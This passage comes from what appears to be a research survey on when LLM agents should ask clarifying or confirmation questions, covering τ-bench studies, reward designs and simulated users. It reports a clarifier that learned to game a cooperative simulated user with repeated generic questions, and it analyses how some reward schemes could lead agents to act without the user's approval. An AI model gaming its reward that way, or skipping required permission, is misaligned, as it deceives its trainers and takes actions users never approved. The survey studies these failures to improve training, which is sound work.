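Asking before every step would be tiresome, so it helps to know which steps decide the outcome. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared attempts at τ-bench tasks with successful reference solutions. They counted how many more or fewer database-changing calls each attempt made than the reference, and did the same for all other steps. They then estimated how each additional deviation affected the odds of success.

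| Model | Retail, database-changing steps | Airline, database-changing steps | Other steps, both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −65% | −87% | −1% to −4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | −55% | −91% | −2% to −11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −92% | −96% | −9% to −19% |

The paper's abstract swaps the highest figures, giving 92% for airline and 96% for retail, but its detailed results match the table. The percentages are reductions in odds, and reading them as reductions in probability exaggerates the effect. An agent that succeeds three times in four has odds of 3 to 1. Cutting those odds by 96% leaves 0.12 to 1, or a success rate of about 11%.

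Some of this effect comes from the scoring rule. τ-bench fails any attempt that leaves the database in the wrong state, so an extra cancellation will usually cause a failure, while an extra look-up can't cause one by itself. The count also misses agents that make the right number of changes with the wrong details, such as the one that exchanged a lamp for another of the same brightness. The regression is good evidence that checks belong before database changes, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes those checks would catch.

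Cuadron and colleagues tested that separately, with a safeguard that interrupts the agent before each call that would change the database. A second model describes the planned call in plain language and asks the simulated customer to approve it. Because the description comes from the call itself, the customer can object if the agent has talked about one flight but is about to book another. But after the customer replies, the system runs the agent's next action without checking again, so a revised action could go through without approval. Database changes made up 14% to 18% of all steps, so the safeguard interrupted about one turn in six.

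On a corrected version of the airline tasks, the confirmation step raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.0% to 68.7%. A reminder of the relevant rules just before the action raised it to 68.0%, and the two together raised it to 78.7%. On the corrected retail tasks, the rate rose from 66.9% to 80.5% with confirmation and to 80.8% with the reminder, but only to 77.7% with both. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.0% on those retail tasks with the full system and 82.3% without it.

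This experiment is some of the most direct evidence that confirmation requests can improve results, though the simulated customer may not account for all of the improvement. The safeguards also trimmed old material from the conversation, and restating a planned action might help an agent notice its own mistake. The system imposed the checks from outside while the agent worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would have taught the agent to make them.

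### A small model of when to ask

The idea of weighing an interruption against its likely benefit is much older than language-model agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected value. Typically, doing nothing is best when the probability is low, acting when it is high, and asking in between. The program needs to be more certain before it acts if the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action would be more annoying then.

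Horvitz gives asking one value if the user wants the service and another if not. To show how a simulated user's mistakes affect the decision, the illustration below separates them out. It is a simplified example in the same tradition, not a published result. An agent has planned one action and can carry it out, ask for confirmation, or do nothing. The quantities are:

- q, the chance that the planned action is wrong
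- G, the reward if a right action goes ahead
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- K, the value recovered when the user refuses a wrong action, for instance because the agent then finds the right one
- a, the false approval rate
- b, the false refusal rate
- c, the cost of asking

Doing nothing earns 0, and so does a right action that the user refuses, before subtracting the cost of asking. The other two options are worth:

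value of acting = (1 − q)G − qL

value of asking = (1 − q)(1 − b)G + q[(1 − a)K − aL] − c

In the second line, a right action goes ahead unless the user wrongly refuses it. A wrong action either meets a refusal, which recovers K, or slips through and costs L. The agent pays c in every case. Subtracting the first line from the second shows that asking beats acting when:

q(1 − a)(K + L) > (1 − q)bG + c

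The left side is the benefit of catching mistakes. K and L appear together because catching a mistake both recovers some value and avoids a loss. The right side is the harm from asking, which comes from the correct actions that the user blocks and from the interruption itself.

Suppose the action has a one in ten chance of being wrong (q = 0.1), G and K are both 1, the user never refuses a right action (b = 0), and asking carries a penalty of 0.2. The condition simplifies to (1 − a)(1 + L) > 2. If the user catches every mistake, the agent should ask whenever L is above 1. If the user approves 90% of wrong actions, asking is better than acting only when L is above 19. If the user approves everything, asking is never better.

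The agent can also do nothing. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1L, which is negative when L is above 9, so in that case doing nothing is better. The next table compares acting without asking, asking first, and doing nothing.

| False approval rate | Asking beats acting | Asking beats doing nothing | Asking is the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L above 1 | Always | L above 1 |
| 0.5 | L above 3 | L below 15 | L between 3 and 15 |
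| 0.9 | L above 19 | L below about 7.9 | Never |
| 1 | Never | L below 7 | Never |

With a 90% false approval rate, asking beats acting when L is above 19, but both are then worse than doing nothing. In this example, asking is never the best option once the false approval rate reaches 80%. The user misses so many mistakes that any possible loss large enough to justify asking is also large enough to justify doing nothing. An agent that learned from such a user would have good reason to act without asking when the possible loss is small and to avoid acting when it is large.

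The penalty for asking, c, matters just as much. If c and b are both 0, asking beats acting for any false approval rate below 1. Asking is then worthwhile even if the user catches only one mistake in a hundred. A simulator that answers endless questions without complaint could therefore encourage an agent to ask too often.

### How a 0-or-1 reward changes the calculation

With τ-bench's reward, a wrong action scores 0, the same as doing nothing in a task where the database needs changing. L is therefore 0, regardless of how much harm the action could do. An unnecessary $50 baggage fee and the loss of a non-refundable ticket count as equally bad. The agent also has no reason to hold back when unsure in such a task, because a guess might succeed and can't score less than 0.

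The reward doesn't penalize asking directly, so c is 0 as long as the conversation stays within its turn limit. Asking can still help, but only slightly. With the same one in ten chance of error and a user who catches half of all mistakes, a confirmation request raises the chance of success by 0.05. If the user also blocks 6% of right actions, the chance falls by 0.054, so asking lowers it by about 0.004 overall. A stop marker in the same message as a "yes" has the same effect as a refusal here, because the action doesn't run. If a wrong action carried a loss of 9, as it might outside the benchmark, catching half of the mistakes would be worth 0.5, ten times as much, and the occasional blocked action would hardly matter.

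A developer might add a step penalty to stop the agent asking useless questions. If the penalty is 0.2 per question and L remains 0, the agent in the example should never ask, even if the user catches every mistake, because it can gain at most 0.1 from asking. A penalty that looks reasonable for useless questions would then also remove the useful ones, since the reward doesn't account for the harm they prevent.

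The obvious remedy of giving wrong actions a negative score may have no effect with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. When a group contains only two different scores, the distance between them doesn't affect the advantages. In the earlier group of eight attempts, changing the two zeros to −9 leaves the advantages at +0.58 and −1.73.

The loss from a wrong action starts to matter when attempts can have a third outcome, such as success after asking. Suppose five of eight attempts act without asking, and four of them score 1 while the fifth is wrong. The other three ask first, succeed, and score 0.8 after a penalty for the question. If the wrong action scores 0, the group's average is 0.8, so the attempts that asked have an advantage of zero. If it scores −9, the average falls to about −0.3 and each attempt that asked has an advantage of about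 +0.34. The four that acted correctly without asking get slightly more, about +0.40 each, but the wrong one gets −2.65, so on balance training discourages acting without asking. A developer who wants GRPO to take serious harm into account therefore needs groups in which some attempts ask and others don't.

### What the small model leaves out

The model covers only one decision. In a real conversation, the answer to one question changes the value of the next, and a user who has approved ten requests in a row may read the eleventh less carefully. The model also assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities. An agent that has misread the policy may be confident in the wrong action, in which case it will underestimate q and skip a check it needs. Finally, the model doesn't describe how an agent learns to choose between the options, and an agent that never asks during training cannot learn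 that asking would have increased its reward.

More recent models deal with some of these problems, mostly for clarification questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates the value of a question before asking it. A language model generates several guesses about what the user wants and estimates how well each fits the conversation. For each guess, the agent then predicts how the user would answer a possible question and how well it could act on the answer. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort of reading and answering the question.

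In a test with household tasks and hidden preferences, this agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. The agent also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. This suggests that these values can be estimated well enough to be useful, at least for questions about missing information. Ordinary reasoning models didn't do this by themselves. They tended to ask fewer questions when the researchers let them reason for longer, even where a question would have helped.

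Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the user correct the agent after it has acted. In a question-answering test where the user could reject a wrong answer and explain what was wrong, their agent asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall. In the small model, an easy correction makes L small, so there is less reason to ask first. Correction works for a wrong answer but not for a deleted file or an irreversible payment. It also depends on the user noticing the mistake. When people checked the simulated user's decisions to accept or correct an answer, they agreed with 72 out of 89.

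*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) focuses on the burden of asking. In its model, several agents share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it, ask the person, or continue with other parts of its task. The model has separate terms for the burden of notifying the person, the time the person takes to answer, and the delay to each task, where the small model has a single c.

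One study shows that the cost of a question depends on who else is waiting. If two agents can't continue without an answer and the person is available half the time, the agent answered second waits two extra periods on average. So no rule that ranks each question on its own always gives the best order. The study's method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In simulations, it reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for deciding when to ask.

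In the same model, an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. That should apply to confirmation too. The airline agent could ask whether to cancel the old booking, then look up new flights before the customer replies. Searching for the answer is less useful for confirmation, since old records might contain a travel date but will rarely contain permission to cancel a particular flight.

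Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, so a and b are both 0. That is a sensible simplification for a question such as which time zone a sales report should use. For confirmation, the assumption removes the main risk, because in the small model asking is safe if the user catches every mistake, however large the possible loss.

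## Simulators that answer too freely and agents that keep asking

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes and has a size, a colour and a payment method in mind. To ask "What size would you like?", an agent has to work out that the size is missing. It can ask "Is there anything else I should know?" without working that out, but a real customer might say no. A language model simulating the customer is often given a written list of wishes and told to reveal them gradually, so it may answer any open question with the next item. The agent can then learn the size, the colour and the payment method by asking the vague question three times.

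A simulated user leaks information when it reveals facts that the agent didn't specifically ask for. Leaks spoil tests, so *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, restricts what its simulated user may reveal, because a leaked preference would make the tasks much easier. In training, leaks also encourage the agent to ask vague questions, which earn as much reward as precise ones and are easier to learn because the same words work in every conversation. Under τ-bench's scoring, the extra questions don't lower the agent's score unless the conversation reaches its turn limit.

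### A model that learned to ask "anything else?"

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask clarifying questions on behalf of a separate agent in τ-bench. They trained only this model, called the clarifier, and left the agent unchanged. The customer opens with a vague request. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the customer one question or stays silent. If the clarifier asks a question, the agent continues with the customer's answer.

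In preliminary runs, the researchers used τ-bench's cooperative style of customer. The clarifier soon settled on repeating generic questions, such as whether the customer had anything to add. The customer answered each with the next part of its hidden goal, so the clarifier earned high rewards. The habit failed in more complex cases that needed a precise question, and the conversations looped.

Deng and colleagues then wrote a stricter simulated customer for training. It reveals a fact only when the question is specific and relevant. It answers a vague question with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or tells the agent to be more specific. If the clarifier sends the placeholder text from its own instructions, the customer replies, "Who are you talking to?" For testing, the researchers went back to the standard customer, which would still have responded to the old habit.

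They describe the preliminary runs without giving figures, and they published no comparison of the same clarifier trained with the helpful simulated user and with the strict one. Their account is good evidence that an agent can exploit a helpful user, but it doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from the strict one.

The strict customer can also withhold too much. A reminder to name every item would probably have brought up Yusuf Rossi's thermostat, but a strict customer might treat it like "Anything else?" and answer "No, that's all" with the thermostat still on its list. The agent would then learn that the reminder is useless.

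### Measuring what a question reveals

The clarifier's reward measures how much easier the customer's goal becomes to predict after a question and its answer:

R = (1/L) Σ log P(gⱼ | x, Q, A, g₁…gⱼ₋₁) − (1/L) Σ log P(gⱼ | x, g₁…gⱼ₋₁)

- g₁ to g_L are the tokens, or short pieces of text, that spell out the customer's true goal, and L is their number
- x is the conversation so far
- Q is the clarifier's question and A is the customer's answer
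- P is the probability that the clarifier's own model gives to each token of the goal when it can see the tokens before it

Both sums run over the whole goal. The first measures how well the model predicts the goal given the question and answer, and the second measures how well it predicts the goal without them. Dividing by L stops long goals from producing larger rewards than short ones. If the clarifier asks no question, R is 0, so a question is worth asking only if it makes the goal easier to predict.

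The training method, a relative of GRPO called DAPO, compares several candidate questions from the same point in the conversation. The second sum is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It sets the level a question has to beat to be better than asking nothing. The formula doesn't test whether the question was good. If "Anything else?" gets a generous answer, R is high, so R depends heavily on how the simulated customer responds.

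In one example, Olivia Lopez wants to exchange her sneakers for a gray leather pair in size 10 and use a gift card. The clarifier asks how she would like to pay, and she says with the gift card. The average log probability of her goal rises from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of +0.65. This means the typical probability of each token rises from about 3.8% to 7.3%. When the clarifier instead asks her to confirm that she still wants the gray leather pair in size 10, she says yes, that's what she asked for, and the reward is −0.05.

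The second question, which Deng and colleagues present as redundant, isn't needed to discover the customer's goal. But it also asks her for confirmation, which τ-bench's policy requires before an exchange. In this experiment, the agent can still ask for permission itself, because only the clarifier is trained on the reward. An agent trained directly on the same reward would lose a little reward each time it made a required check and the customer said yes.

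Another of their examples shows that a good clarification question may do little to secure permission. A customer wants a cabin upgrade for up to $600 but doesn't say whether the limit covers the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The agent buys the upgrade, and the clarifier, which always waits for a tool call, asks about the budget only afterward. The price is acceptable, so the result looks correct, but the customer never approved the purchase.

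### Fewer questions and slightly better results

The table compares different clarifiers working with the same agent, Qwen3-8B, with success rates averaged over three runs.

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Average success | Clarifier calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
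| Trained on the first half of the formula only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the full reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Calls fell sharply, from 4.2 to 1.3, but success rose only slightly. With the trained clarifier, the agent solved about two more of the 115 retail tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks per run than it did with no clarifier. Questions had little room to help, because the agent solved only 18% of tasks even when the customer stated every requirement in the first message. Most of its failures therefore had a cause other than missing requirements.

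Stronger agents gained more. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, average success rose from 33.3% without a clarifier to 39.7% with the trained one. An untrained clarifier based on the larger Qwen3-8B did almost as well, at 39.6%, but made 2.7 calls per task compared with 0.7 for the trained one. The trained clarifier's main advantage over it was therefore that customers had fewer questions to answer.

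### Tying information to success

A developer can also limit the agent's reward for getting information, rather than making the user stricter. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a turn according to how much the reply changes the agent's next action. It compares the probability of the action the agent chose, given the real reply, with the probability of the same action if the reply were replaced with "No information found". The agent also gets a reward for completing the task. When the attempts in a group have different results, the method gives the information reward less weight, so the agent learns mainly from success and failure.

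The researchers checked whether this reward favoured generic questions. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards, 58.8% were targeted clarification questions and 12.4% were generic ones. When they removed the rule that adjusts the weight, generic questions became much more frequent and conversations grew longer. Training on the information reward alone was even worse. The larger model then averaged 0.31 across all tasks, compared with 0.46 for the full method.

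This reward would treat confirmation differently from Deng and colleagues' version. If an agent waits for permission, a "yes" makes the cancellation much more likely to be its next action, so the question should earn a reward even though it reveals nothing new about the customer's goal. An agent that would cancel regardless of the customer's answer would earn nothing for asking. Unfortunately, "May I look up your reservation?" could earn a reward in the same way. Kong and colleagues didn't test either kind of request.

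### Separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses over-asking more directly with a training method called CIGAsk. The agent answers sometimes ambiguous questions about financial tables and text, and takes no consequential actions. In one example, the simulated user asks for an "operating loss carryforward" without giving a year. When a model without this training asked for more context, the user just repeated the query, and the model gave a wrong answer. The trained agent asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and found the right figure.

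The reward for what to ask resembles the clarifier's. It compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, but a frozen copy of the model calculates the probabilities. When the researchers had the agent score its own questions during training instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

The reward for when to ask is a bonus that depends on a label in the data:

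- ambiguous query, agent asks: +0.3
- ambiguous query, agent doesn't ask: −0.3
- clear query, agent asks: −0.3
- clear query, agent doesn't ask: 0

The researchers trained versions with and without each part, and the next table shows the results from one training run of each. The answer score, F1, measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Rewards in addition to the answer score | Answer score | Answer score after asking | Asks on ambiguous queries | Asks on clear queries |
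|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| What to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| When to ask | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mostly determines how often the agent asks, and the information reward improves the answers it gives afterwards. Together they produce the best score but also the most unnecessary questions. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, about six in ten of the conversations in which the full version asked something began with a clear query. The bonus is also the same whether the agent asks one question or three, the maximum, so it doesn't discourage the second and third.

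The bonus for when to ask looks easier to adapt to confirmation than the reward for what to ask. A developer could use the company's policy to label the tool calls that need permission, then reward the agent for asking before those calls and penalise it for asking before a look-up. The score wouldn't depend on how much the user's answer revealed.

CIGAsk also uses a strict simulated user, a model prompted to answer only the point in question, in under 20 words, and to push back if the question is vague. Following these rules takes a capable enough model. With a 3-billion-parameter model as the user, the agent learned to ask on only 46% of ambiguous queries. In a check of eight cases, that model's reply matched the user's real meaning once, while a 7-billion-parameter model got all eight right. A simulated user that answers good questions badly can therefore teach an agent to stop asking them.

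### Rules that limit questions

Several other projects restrict questions by rule, again mainly clarifying questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) remove details from complete requests made by real users of a commercial assistant. Their simulated user reveals a missing detail only if the agent's question matches it in meaning, and deflects irrelevant or repeated questions. In training, a question that brings out nothing new scores below the average for that point in the conversation. The reward for each question is capped, so the agent can't keep earning more by packing requests into one message. The trained model asked for missing information on over 88% of vague requests without over-asking on complete ones.

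This design prevents agents from fishing for information, but the simulated user can reveal only details the researchers removed, and it deflects any other question, even a sensible one. "Shall I go ahead?" doesn't ask for any of those details, so the simulated user would have no basis for answering it properly.

*IntentRL* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) enforces similar limits with numerical thresholds. Its agent asks a user about a research report before another system spends perhaps half an hour preparing it. A program measures how similar each question is in meaning to the conversation so far and to a list of the user's hidden wishes. A question counts as a repeat if its similarity to the conversation is above 0.92, and as irrelevant if its similarity to the list is below 0.8. A language model writes a proper answer only if the question passes both checks.

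The agent loses 4 points the first time it repeats a question and 8 the second time, while a good question earns at most 3. It also loses points for restating the original request. Without these penalties, the share of its questions that matched a hidden wish fell from 36% to 13%, and the share of wishes it uncovered fell from 27% to 16%.

Such rules suit an interview about a report, but they would cause trouble for confirmation, because a good confirmation request repeats what the user asked for. Suppose an agent gets permission to buy a ticket for $180, and the price then rises to $240. The second request might differ from the first only in the price, so the program could reject it as a repeat even though the user's answer may well have changed.

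Luo and colleagues also limit the conversation to nine rounds. Going from three rounds to nine uncovered more of the user's wishes and improved the reports, but going to twelve made them slightly worse. Deng and colleagues saw a similar pattern on τ-bench, where success peaked at a moderate number of permitted questions. A limit prevents endless questioning but doesn't teach the agent which questions to save for later.

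How much an agent loses by running out of questions depends on what it still needs to know. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at fixed points in a task, without waiting for them to ask. In one set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work solved 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Agents that learned it after 70% did no better than those that never learned it. In software repair, however, learning a missing rule or threshold still helped after 90% of the work, with a success rate of 68%, compared with 56% without it. Confirmation requests also tend to come late, just before the action, so an agent that has used up its questions on details may have none left when it needs permission.

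The strictest rule is in *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025), where the agent must follow a person's answer with an action rather than another question. The agent operates phones and computers and may ask for help when a screen shows a fault, a sensitive action, missing information or several reasonable choices. Of these cases, sensitive actions, such as granting access to the user's location, are the closest to confirmation. The trained 32-billion-parameter model chose the right step in 94% of the sensitive cases, compared with 78% for the model it started from. The researchers didn't test the agent without this rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

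The ban stops the agent from asking about the same screen over and over, but the first answer doesn't always settle the matter. The airline customer who agreed to cancel the ticket but not to rebook changed the plan, and the agent might reasonably ask to confirm the new one. Answers can also get lost. When Bao and colleagues deleted sentences from the simulated user's replies, the simulator had no information about which ones the agent had missed. Asking again is then the right thing to do, and both the ban and a penalty for repeats would discourage it.

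Agents may also overfit to predictable users. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating training tasks, compared a simulated user at temperature 0.1 with one at 1.0. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher training rewards but did worse on τ²-bench. The experiment didn't examine questions separately, but it suggests that an agent might learn the quirks of a rigid set of rules instead of what makes a question useful.

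### How much a "yes" can give away

A plain "yes" gives an agent little information to exploit. In information theory, learning which of two equally likely options is true provides one bit, while learning which of eight equally likely lamps a customer wants provides three. If a user approves 95% of requests, a "yes" provides about 0.07 bits. A "no" provides about 4.3 bits but is rare, so the average answer provides about 0.29. If the user approves every request, the answer provides no information.

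Leakage can still occur if the simulated user says more than yes or no. Asked "Shall I exchange the lamp?", a helpful customer might reply, "Yes, for the less bright one, and put the refund on my gift card." An agent could then learn to find out what the customer wants by proposing a half-finished plan, apparently for permission, and letting the customer complete it. If there are eight possible lamps and the customer says only yes or no, an agent that guesses at random needs 4.5 proposals on average, but it needs to guess only once if the customer names the right lamp after a wrong guess.

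None of these studies measured how often simulated users add hints or corrections to their answers to confirmation requests, or whether such answers lead agents to ask for confirmation too often. Olivia Lopez's reply is a single example, and it added no new information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user make corrections, but only after the agent had committed to an answer.

A good rule might let the simulated customer correct a detail that the agent has stated wrongly, but not supply one that the agent left out. "Shall I exchange it for the medium-brightness lamp?" would then get "No, the less bright one", while "Shall I exchange the lamp?" would get "For which one?" Forbidding all corrections would be a poor solution, because people do correct a plan when they notice a mistake in it. A customer who only says "no" also prevents the wrong exchange but leaves the agent guessing at the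 right one, which makes asking less valuable.

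## Patience: what a question costs the agent

A simulated user's patience is the number of questions it answers before it penalises the agent, refuses to answer or leaves. τ-bench's scoring does not penalise questions until the conversation reaches its turn limit. Developers who want fewer questions have discouraged them in several ways. In the table, "result" is the score for the task and n is the number of questions.

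| What makes questions costly | Formula | Habit it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| A discount per turn | result × γⁿ | Ask only when fairly unsure |
| A fixed penalty per question | result − c × n | Look things up before asking |
| A penalty scaled to effort | result − the summed effort of all answers | Ask what the user can answer easily |
| A budget | patience left = patience − cost of the message | Save questions for where they help most |
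| A user who may stop at any point | chance of answering b questions or fewer, out of B = (b/B)^α | Ask the most valuable question first |
| A user who turns hostile | chance of an outburst rises with each failure or delay | Finish quickly |

### Free questions and fatal ones

*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent that decides for itself when to stop asking clarification questions needs some kind of penalty. Each reply from the user makes a correct final answer more likely, so without a penalty the agent could go on asking forever. The same applies to confirmation if the user catches even an occasional mistake.

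At the other extreme, a user who hangs up at the first question teaches the agent never to ask. Less impatient users also discourage asking. Suppose the reward is 1 for the right outcome and 0 for anything else, and that a user who is asked a question leaves one time in five and otherwise corrects any mistake the agent was about to make. Asking then earns 0.8 on average, so an agent that is more than 80% sure it is right earns more by skipping the check and acting without permission.

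### Discounts and fixed penalties

A discount has the same effect as a small risk of losing the customer at every question. With γ at 0.9, an agent that asks once can earn at most 0.9, so it never gains from confirming an action it is more than 90% sure of, however reliably the user catches mistakes. The discount discourages clarifying questions less, because a question that raises the chance of success from 10% to 80% is well worth asking even if it reduces the reward by a tenth. Confirming adds less, because the agent is usually fairly confident by the time it has a particular cancellation to propose.

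Some discounts penalize early delays more than late ones. *UserBench* (2025), a test of how well agents discover what users want, multiplies the credit for a suitable option by 1/(i + 1), where i is the turn on which the agent first finds it. Waiting from the first turn to the second cuts the credit from a half to a third, but waiting from the ninth to the tenth cuts it only from a tenth to an eleventh. As a training reward, this formula would penalize early clarification heavily and late confirmation very little. In the test, allowing more turns didn't reliably improve results.

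*Ask When It Pays* (2026), which tests agents that navigate to a particular object, sets a separate penalty for each of four types of question. It multiplies success by exp(−Σ wₜnₜ), where wₜ is the penalty for a type and nₜ is the number of questions of that type. The penalties are fixed in advance, and repeating a question incurs the same penalty again. A developer could adapt this to confirmation by giving "May I look up your reservation?" a large penalty and "Shall I cancel it?" a small one.

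A fixed penalty for asking a question gives the agent a reason to look for the answer elsewhere first. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent asks at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. A high penalty therefore delays a clarification question but doesn't rule it out. An agent that needs confirmation can rarely find permission by searching, so a high penalty leaves it to choose between acting without permission and giving up.

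*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model across a range of penalties for asking questions, so that a developer can later change how readily the model asks by stating a different penalty. Average reward improved at every penalty tested. In principle, a developer could set a lower penalty for an agent with access to important records.

Some rewards also penalise the agent for failing to ask. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the agent loses 2 points if it answers an incomplete query before the last turn of the conversation, and 0.8 if it asks a question that addresses none of the missing details. A question earns 0.8 if it addresses some of them and 1 if it addresses them all. If the agent is still asking on the last turn, it loses 2. This scoring discourages both guessing and endless questions, but a plain request for permission addresses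 no missing details, so it would lose as many points as a vague question.

*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a customer-service chatbot to collect market information from customers, such as whether a trader has noticed a backlog of iron ore. Its questions serve the company and are neither clarification nor confirmation. The chatbot loses points when a customer refuses or ignores a question, and gains points for backing off after a refusal. These rules alone might teach it never to ask, so it is also penalized heavily for staying passive on consecutive turns. With GPT-4o mini writing the replies, it got the information in 87% of simulated conversations and needed 1.9 turns on average, compared with 86% and 3.1 turns for the best prompted chatbot.

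Penalising the agent in this way for not asking would be a mistake when training it to confirm, because on most turns it has nothing to confirm. A penalty for unapproved actions avoids this problem.

### Charging for the user's effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, priced clarification questions by how hard they are to answer. They rewrote precise software and research tasks as vague ones, and gave the simulated user the precise version. The user sorts each of the agent's questions into one of these groups:

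- low effort: the precise task contains the answer
- medium effort: it doesn't, so the user thinks about the question and then says something like "I don't know" (−0.1)
- high effort: the user would have to do extra work, such as reading code or documentation (−0.5)

The agent gets a bonus of 0.05 if all the questions are low-effort. A separate part of the reward covers the user's preferences about how the agent communicates.

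The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the functions in a program that need changing. During training, its questions rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 per session, mainly because it asked more low-effort ones. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then declined. Without the effort penalty, both medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing. In a comparison of reward settings, the model asked an average of 4.65 questions with no penalty, 0.81 with the penalty alone, and 1.10 with the penalty and the bonus.

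Asking fewer questions did not hurt the results. On vague tasks, the agent scored 56.3 out of 100 when trained with the full reward, 53.4 without the effort penalty, and 56.8 with task success as the only reward. It learned to ask on every vague task and seldom on precise ones.

The published formula weakens the penalty by limiting each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1 before attempts are compared. An attempt that fails completely therefore scores 0 whether the agent asked no questions or five exhausting ones, so the penalty only has an effect when the agent gets at least part of the task right.

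Sun and colleagues also tested the agents with 33 people who had programming experience. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people judged the number about right in 79%. It also asked more high-effort questions than the untrained model and GPT-5, and some participants complained of excessive or generic questions. The researchers attributed this partly to a gap between simulated and real effort.

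This scale would understate the effort of confirming an action. "Shall I cancel the reservation?" counts as low-effort if the user's instructions mention cancelling, and as medium-effort if they don't. Neither rating includes the work of reading and checking the details, which is most of the effort behind a careful "yes". Some of the simulated users also have fixed preferences about when the agent asks questions. One preference is labelled "only_begin", apparently for people who want all the questions at the start. An agent that respects this preference can't ask for permission just before it acts.

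### Budgets that run out

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao et al., 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, a test in which the user's patience limits what the agent can do. The user starts with 10 units of patience. A clarification question uses 2, a rejected proposal 4 and an unreadable message 1. If the agent tries to ask a question without enough units left, it has to submit its best solution immediately. A less patient "Spontaneous" user starts with 7 units, enough for three questions, and a more patient "Dependent" user starts with 12, enough for six.

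A question uses 2 units of patience, a rejected proposal uses 4, and an accepted proposal uses none. On average, proposing a solution therefore uses less patience than asking a question whenever the agent is more than half sure it is right. This is reasonable if a rejected proposal only wastes the user's time, but the same agent can also change a shop's or an airline's database, and those changes use no patience. An agent that cancels the wrong flight is not penalised until the final score, but it loses 2 units if it asks first.

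Clarifying questions still improved results under this budget. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, allowing them raised success from 49.9% to 67.6% on the retail tasks, from 46.6% to 55.3% on the airline tasks, and from 52.5% to 54.8% in an online shop. An agent that never asked questions still used more than half of the user's patience in the online shop, presumably on rejected proposals. Zhang and colleagues tested existing models without training them, so these results don't show what habits agents would learn from training under such a budget.

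*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains a programming agent to maximize its reward while keeping its average number of questions per conversation below a set limit. The agent can ask several questions about a confusing task if it asks none about a clear one. The simulated user counts each question separately, so packing four questions into one message doesn't lower the count.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) may have the most useful rule for confirmation. It limits only the questions an agent chooses to ask and exempts required exchanges. The confirmations that τ-bench's policy requires wouldn't count toward the limit, so the agent would never have to choose between asking about a seat preference now and asking for permission later.

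### Users who may leave at any point

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) compared training with patient and impatient users. They removed up to 15 details from descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to ask for them. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final description. The patient user answered every question. The impatient user's stopping point came from the formula in the table, with α set to 1.5 and B set to the number of questions the agent could ask. When the agent can ask ten questions, this user answers about 6.5 on average and has a 16% chance of stopping by the third.

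The researchers drew one stopping point for each group of 32 attempts so that no attempt would score worse than the others just because its user left earlier. They expected training with the impatient user to teach the agent to ask its most valuable questions first.

| Training | Patient test user | Impatient test user | Impatient test user, agent decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the patient user | 78.2% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
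| With the impatient user | 76.4% | 65.9% | 57.7% |

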